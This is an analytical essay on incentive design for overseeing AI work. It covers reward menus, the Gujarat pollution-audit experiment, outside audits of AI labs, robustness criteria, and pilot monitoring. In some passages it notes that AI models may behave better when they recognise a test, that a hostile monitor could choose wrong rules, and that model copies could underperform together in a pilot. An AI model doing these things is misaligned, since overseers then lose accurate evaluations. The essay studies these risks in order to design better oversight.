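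The developer can do better by writing the reward rules itself, one for each bias the agent might have, and letting the monitor pick one. Each rule charges the agent in proportion to its spending, at a rate that exactly cancels the bias it is meant for. Every rule also allows exactly two orders outside the normal range, such as buying $1,600 worth of computing time or selling $600 worth. The rewards for these two orders attract the agent only when the bias left after the charge pushes its preferred amount above $1,000 or below $0.

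Suppose the agent's bias is $300. The monitor wants $100 of overspending, so it would like to pick the rule for a $200 bias. But under that rule, the agent would buy $1,600 worth in the 10% of cases where the audit needs more than $900. The typical error, measured against what the monitor wants, would rise from $100 to $174. The monitor therefore picks the rule for $300, and the agent buys exactly what the audit needs.

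Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for any monitor whose bias is within a known limit. If the limit is $100 in either direction, the larger absurd order has to be above about $1,558. The developer needs no other information about the monitor's bias.

The proof assumes that the monitor sees the agent's bias perfectly and that both models' losses grow with the square of the error. The menu is robust to the monitor's preferences but not to its mistakes, and if the monitor honestly misjudges the bias by $50, one order in 20 is absurd. The monitor must also dislike the absurd orders, so a hostile one could pick the wrong rule on purpose. A developer could hardly include an extreme action in a reward rule if that action would be ruinous.

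### When the audited party pays the auditor

An outside audit firm usually gets its fee from the company it audits. If it loses clients by reporting faults, its catch reward is negative. In the solver-auditor game, a catch reward no higher than the cost of an audit leads to an equilibrium in which the auditor never audits and the solver always misbehaves.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. The regulator could revoke auditors' licences for false reports, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about $480 per audit, while a proper audit of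 a typical textile plant cost about $800. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
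4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges made secret back-checks at some of the other plants, which were still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

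The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but auditors working under them still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

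Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The estimate falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues believe those readings are genuine. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

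The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. Plants up to 1.5 times over the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants more than ten times over. As in the solver-auditor game, detection changes behaviour only if the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rules.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. They argue that the parts depend on one another:

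- Higher pay is easy to pocket without back-checks. Doing the work properly added about $520 to an auditor's costs, while the average fee rose by only $420.
- Back-checks are weak if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still attracts clients.
- Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements.

They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They also warn that the effects could fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

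### Who selects and pays AI evaluators

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies' minimum standards for safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a standard to audit against.

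Each company hires its own auditor, so the arrangement looks more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. The table compares it with other arrangements.

| Evaluator | Who selects | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, with little scrutiny |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | Random draw | Central fund | Engineering colleges |
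| Auditor of a US AI company | The company | Presumably the company | No check among the published deadlines |
| Hired red team | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Participant in Gray Swan's 2025 contest | Anyone could enter | A prize fund | AI judges, with appeals to government experts |

A red team has less reason to hide faults when its report is for the developer's own use, because the developer wants to know about them. The conflict of interest arises when the report is meant to reassure someone else. Government bodies such as UK AISI don't depend on fees from the developers they evaluate, which removes the financial part of the conflict.

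Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Gujarat results show the question is reasonable.

### What carries over from Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues believe that third-party auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market. In every market they knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The six AI companies could avoid this by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign the auditors. The fee would have to cover the real cost of the work.

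Yearly random assignment would work less well for AI companies than for textile plants. An auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, and few audit firms may be able to do the job. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to learn a lot about each client. They add that audit firms in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American experience shows concern for reputation isn't enough without supervision.

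Back-checks would also need a different design. Checking 20% of six audits a year means repeating about one, so most auditors could expect not to be checked. A back-checker could instead repeat a random part of every audit. This is fairly simple when that part is a test another firm can run on a saved copy of the same model, but harder when it is a judgement on which two competent auditors might disagree, such as whether a company's safety plan is adequate.

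Duflo and colleagues mention another method, proposed by the economist David Rahman in 2012, in which the principal secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI company's board could plant a flaw in a test copy of a model, much as a developer might for a bounty, but it would have to keep the flaw secret from the staff who deal with the auditor.

Scheduled audits can miss problems in both settings. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls that day. An AI system may likewise behave better when it recognises a test, and Bergemann and colleagues note that whether it believes it is being tested depends on how realistic the test is. Repeating the same test on the same model would not reveal the problem, because the model could recognise it again. The auditor would also need records of the model's behaviour in ordinary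 use.

The most important difference is what happens after a bad report. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, but plants slightly over the limit still did little. The American commitments are voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering binding rules. If an honest audit leads to no penalty, a better-paid and more independent auditor may produce a more accurate report without changing what the company does.

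## Testing a scheme and revising it when the environment changes

Every oversight scheme depends on estimates that the developer makes before it has paid anyone, and some of them will be wrong or go out of date. A developer can prepare for this in five steps:

1. Write down the costs, skills and populations it considers possible.
2. Work out its own result at the edges of that range, and wherever participants would change their behaviour.
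3. Choose a rule by a stated standard of robustness.
4. Try the rule on a small scale and set warning levels.
5. Revise the rule when results cross a warning level.

### Checking the edges of the range

Suppose a confirmed fault is worth $60 to the developer, and a reviewer who skims finds one 10% of the time at no cost. The developer thinks careful reading costs the reviewer between $8 and $12 and finds a fault 40% to 50% of the time. The table gives the developer's average result per review for the four combinations of lowest and highest cost and detection rate.

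| Cost and success rate of careful reading | $26 bonus | $31 bonus | $41 bonus | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8, 50% | $17.00 | $14.50 | $9.50 | $20.00 |
| $12, 50% | $3.40 | $14.50 | $9.50 | $15.00 |
| $8, 40% | $3.40 | $11.60 | $7.60 | $13.33 |
| $12, 40% | $3.40 | $2.90 | $7.60 | $8.00 |

The $26 bonus produces careful work in only one corner, the $31 bonus in three and the $41 bonus in all four.

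A scheme's worst case can lie away from the corners. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) points out that the most harmful shortcut is one just good enough to tempt the agent. Suppose careful reading costs $10 and succeeds half the time, the bonus is $31, and reviewers get a free tool. If the tool finds nothing, reviewers ignore it and the developer earns $14.50, the same as if the tool found as many faults as careful reading. But if the tool succeeds slightly more than 18% of the time, reviewers switch to it and the developer earns about $5.

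The best payment rule also depends on which possibilities the developer can exclude. Suppose two reviewers have the same options and work on separate tasks, and careful work always produces $100 at a cost of $25. If they may have one hidden shortcut, paying each reviewer $50 for success guarantees the developer $25 per reviewer. In Kambhampati's example, paying the $50 only when both succeed raises the guarantee to $37.50 per reviewer, because each reviewer then earns less if the other takes the shortcut.

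### How the standard changes the decision

A developer with a table of results still needs a way to compare the rules. Suppose rule A yields 100, 40 and 20 in three environments, and rule B yields 60, 55 and 30. A rule's regret in an environment is how far its result falls short of the better of the two. Under minimax regret, the developer picks the rule whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is rule A, whose largest regret is 15, compared with 40 for rule B.

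| Standard | Rule A | Rule B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result | 20 | 30 | B |
| Largest regret | 15 | 40 | A |
| Smallest share of the best result | 67% | 60% | A |
| Equal-weight average | 53.3 | 48.3 | A |

For the bonuses, the worst-case standard picks $41, while minimax regret picks $31.

*The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2024) traces the worst-case standard to Abraham Wald in 1945 and the regret standard to Leonard Savage in 1951. Economists applied minimax regret to hidden effort as early as 1978, according to *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023). Each standard suits a different situation and has its own weakness.

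- **Worst case** makes sense when the developer could not recover from a bad result, or when it must satisfy someone who distrusts its estimates. It ignores everything that happens outside the worst environment.
- **Minimax regret** makes sense when missed opportunities matter and the developer has listed all its serious alternatives. Adding a third rule that yields 10, 90 and 10 would raise A's largest regret to 50 and leave B's at 40, so the choice would switch to B even though nobody would pick the new rule.
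- **The share of the best result** is useful when the stakes could be tiny or enormous. It depends on where zero lies. If both rules also had a fixed cost of 10, the smallest shares would be 50% for A and 56% for B, and B would win.
- **The equal-weight average** is reasonable when the developer will meet many environments and has no reason to think one more likely than another. It depends on how the developer divides them up. If it had listed three versions of the third environment, B would win by 41 to 40.

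The standards diverge further as the range widens. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, compares them for a seller who knows only the lowest and highest value a buyer might have. If these are $1 and $100, a seller following the worst-case rule charges $1 and could miss out on $99. Under the minimax-regret rule, the seller draws a random price of at least $36.79. The seller then misses out on at most $36.79 on average, but earns nothing from a buyer whose value is below that. A third rule guarantees the seller about 18% of the buyer's value, whatever that value is. Hartline prefers this third standard when the scale is unknown, as it often is for the harm a fault could cause.

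A developer may be able to do reasonably well by several standards at once. In a pricing problem where the seller knows the average value and the maximum, Anunrojwong and colleagues found that a rule built for one standard could achieve as little as 44% to 68% of the best possible score on another. A rule designed for all three standards achieved at least 92% on each. The developer choosing between A and B could use A for 65% of the work and B for the rest. If results are proportional to the amount of work, this mix yields 86, 45.25 and 23.5, and it beats A alone on worst result, largest regret and smallest share.

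### Is worst-case design too pessimistic?

Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, give a simple version of the objection to the worst-case standard. One mechanism always yields 1, and another yields 2 in every environment except one, where it yields 0. Under the worst-case standard, the designer chooses the first, even if the bad environment is very unlikely. Brooks and Du reply that the guarantee is only a guide, and that the designer should look at the worst environment and judge whether it is plausible. If it isn't, the designer can remove it from the range and recalculate.

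This check matters most when extreme costs determine the answer. *Procurement without Priors* (2025) notes that a buyer's worst-case rule depends on the highest possible cost. If that cost is too high for any rule to guarantee a gain, many rules tie in the worst case. According to *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026), the tied rules can include the kind Börgers objected to, which another rule matches or beats in every case.

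In *Robust Procurement*, Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2025) have the designer first shortlist the rules with the best guarantee, then use its own estimates to choose among them. In their model, when only suppliers' costs are uncertain, the buyer keeps its original plan for low-cost suppliers and sets a minimum purchase from high-cost ones, in case these are more common than it expected. They also consider a looser shortlist that admits any rule with at least a given fraction of the best guarantee. If the fraction is two-thirds, A and B both qualify, and the developer uses its estimates to choose between them.

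Removing environments also carries a risk, because a guarantee can fail just outside the remaining range. *Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) shows this for a seller who knows only the median buyer's value, and wages have the same problem. Suppose the developer can observe whether reviewers read carefully, values careful reading at $30 per reviewer, and knows only that at least half of reviewers have costs of $10 or less. Offering $10 guarantees the developer an average gain of at least $10 per reviewer approached, because at least half accept and each of them yields $20. If every reviewer's cost is instead $10.01, nobody accepts and the developer gains nothing.

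To fix this, they add every population close to the original range and recalculate. Suppose the developer allows for costs that differ from its description by 10 cents per reviewer on average. The best single offer is then $12. Raising one reviewer's cost from $10 to above $12 adds more than $2 to the total error, so at most 5% of reviewers can drop out. At least 45% still accept, which guarantees $8.10. If the average error turns out to be 12 cents, the guarantee falls only to $7.92.

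### Pilots and warning levels

The developer can find out which corner of the table it is in by running a pilot that randomly offers half the reviewers $31 per fault and the other half $41. If careful reading costs $12 and succeeds 40% of the time, the first group skims and finds faults in 10% of its reviews, while the second finds them in 40%. In the other three corners, the two groups do equally well, and the developer can keep the smaller bonus. If both groups find faults in only 10% of reviews, the true cost may be above the range.

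A developer can learn little from a short pilot about shortcuts that reviewers take months to discover, so it also needs warning levels. Suppose it expects at least 40% of reviews to produce a confirmed fault, and investigates whenever 100 reviews produce fewer than 30. At a true rate of 40%, chance alone sets off the warning about 1.5% of the time, or once every five or six years if the developer checks monthly. If half the reviewers start skimming and the rate falls to 25%, the warning has an 85% chance of going off in the first month.

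Frequent false alarms would be expensive. Kambhampati quotes the economists Barry Nalebuff and Joseph Stiglitz, who wrote in 1983 that adapting a piece rate is "costly and contentious". Before changing the payment, the developer should find out what triggered the warning, since most warning signs also have an innocent explanation.

| Scheme and sign | Possible problem | Other explanation | How to tell them apart |
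|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty: fewer people search | The prize no longer covers their costs | The system has fewer flaws to find | Ask people who left what a search costs them |
| Bounty: the share of valid reports falls | Genuine finders are leaving | More people are sending guesses | Count valid severe reports separately |
| Bounty or red team: duplicates rise | Everyone uses the same tools | Few flaws remain | Pay some testers to search neglected areas |
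| Annotation: more people pass the check questions | They recognise the questions or use AI | They are taking more care | Use new questions and recheck ordinary work |
| Grading without a key: agreement rises | Graders share a shortcut, such as favouring long answers | The answers are easier to grade | Compare a random sample with expert verdicts |
| Debate: the judge is right less often on known questions | Misleading arguments have improved | The questions are harder | Repeat an earlier set of questions |
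| AI monitoring: the audit rate falls | The auditor has stopped checking | The solver behaves better | Review random answers that the auditor passed |
| Outside audits: reported violations fall | Auditors are hiding them | The system is safer | Have someone else repeat part of the audit |

Percentages can mislead without the underlying numbers. If valid reports stay at 20 while total reports rise from 100 to 400, the valid share falls from 20% to 5%, even though no genuine finder has left. A healthy percentage can also hide a heavier workload, as when curl's confirmed rate recovered in 2026 while its reports doubled.

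### Narrowing the safety margin as data arrive

A developer can also use the data from ordinary work to improve its payments. This is difficult when it pays graders by comparing their reports, because a badly chosen payment encourages false reports, and the developer would then use those reports to set the next payment. Han and colleagues, whose image-labelling example showed how a safety margin protects against wrong estimates, propose a method that keeps honesty the best choice throughout:

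1. For an initial period, the developer buys true labels from an expert and pays labellers for matching them.
2. It uses the labellers' reports to estimate how often they agree, then sets payments with a wide safety margin.
3. It keeps those payments fixed for a period, re-estimates from all the reports so far, and narrows the margin. Each period is twice as long as the one before.

The allowance for error shrinks with the square root of the number of reports, so four times as many reports halve it. The total overpayment grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, and Han and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better. By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues' search over reward tables for a solver and an auditor had to try tables that might work badly.

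In 1,000 runs of a simulation with three labellers and a million tasks, the method never made lying or laziness worthwhile. But the initial period took up roughly 100,000 tasks. At the prices in the simulation, the expert's labels for these would cost about a third as much as the labellers' effort on all million tasks. The researchers also set the margins using the labellers' true accuracy, which a real developer wouldn't know.

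The method assumes that skills stay constant, although the margin absorbs small changes. A narrow margin absorbs less, and averaging in old data can obscure a recent change. If labellers are 90% accurate for 100,000 reports and then 80% accurate for the next 10,000, their average accuracy over all the reports is still 89%. A developer that expects skills to change should therefore stop narrowing the margin at some point and give more weight to recent reports.

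### Repeating a linear contract

Liu (2022), in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, asks whether the developer should still pay reviewers a share of the result (a linear contract) when it can learn from one reviewer before hiring the next. The answer depends on how reviewers' options change over time.

Suppose the developer knows only about the careful review, which costs $25 and produces $100, and offers the first reviewer half. That reviewer might do the careful review or use a quick method that costs $4 and produces $64. The table shows the developer's best offer to the second reviewer, who is also the last, and what that offer guarantees.

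| How options change | After a careful review | After the quick method |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer's hidden options are unrelated | 50% share, $25 | 50% share, $25 |
| New options appear but old ones remain | 50% share, $25 | 25% share, $36 |
| Options never change | 50% share, $50 | 25% share, $36 |

If options never change, a careful first review shows that nothing available pays better at a half share, so repeating the offer guarantees $50. If new options can appear, the developer can't draw that conclusion. AI tools keep improving, so the developer should rarely rely on the bottom row. Even the middle row fails if an owner withdraws a tool.

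Liu proves that, among plans that don't use random draws, a series of linear contracts has the best guarantee in all three cases. But the best first share may differ from the best share for a single hire. In a two-period example where options only accumulate, the developer should start with a higher share, which makes it more likely to discover valuable methods. If options never change, the developer should start with a lower one.

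The proof requires the developer to observe each reviewer's method after the work, including its cost and its range of results. Liu calls this a strong assumption. The proof also requires each reviewer to care only about their own period.

### When participants try to shape the next rule

Han and colleagues make a similar assumption, that labellers care only about their pay for the current task. But a reviewer who expects to keep working has a reason to mislead the developer. Suppose the same reviewer works both periods in the last example and knows the quick method from the start. Using it immediately earns $28, but the share then drops to 25% and the second review earns $12, for a total of $40. Reading carefully in the first period earns $25 and keeps the share at 50%, so using the quick method in the second earns $28, for a total of $53. The reviewer therefore hides the quick method in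 the first period, and the developer's guarantee for the second review stays at $25 instead of rising to $36.

Pilots have the same weakness, because a reviewer can gain by deliberately doing worse work. A reviewer whose careful reading costs $8 and succeeds half the time nets an average of $7.50 per review at the $31 bonus, compared with $3.10 for skimming. If skimming during the pilot persuades the developer to raise the bonus to $41, the reviewer gives up $4.40 per pilot review and gains $5 on every later one. The developer then pays a higher bonus for careful reading that was already worth the reviewer's while at $31. With labellers, Han and colleagues' method can tolerate a few deliberate lies, but only if the lies shift its estimates by less than the safety margin.

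If someone who finds a flaw expects the bounty to double, they gain by delaying their report as long as the chance that someone else will report it first is below 50%. Backdated increases like OpenAI's reduce the incentive to wait.

The developer can fix each reviewer's and annotator's terms for a stated period and use one group's results only to set another group's pay, as it does when setting wages from a sample. This works only if the groups don't coordinate. It may fail for copies of one AI model, because copies that value one another's rewards could all underperform in the pilot without communicating.
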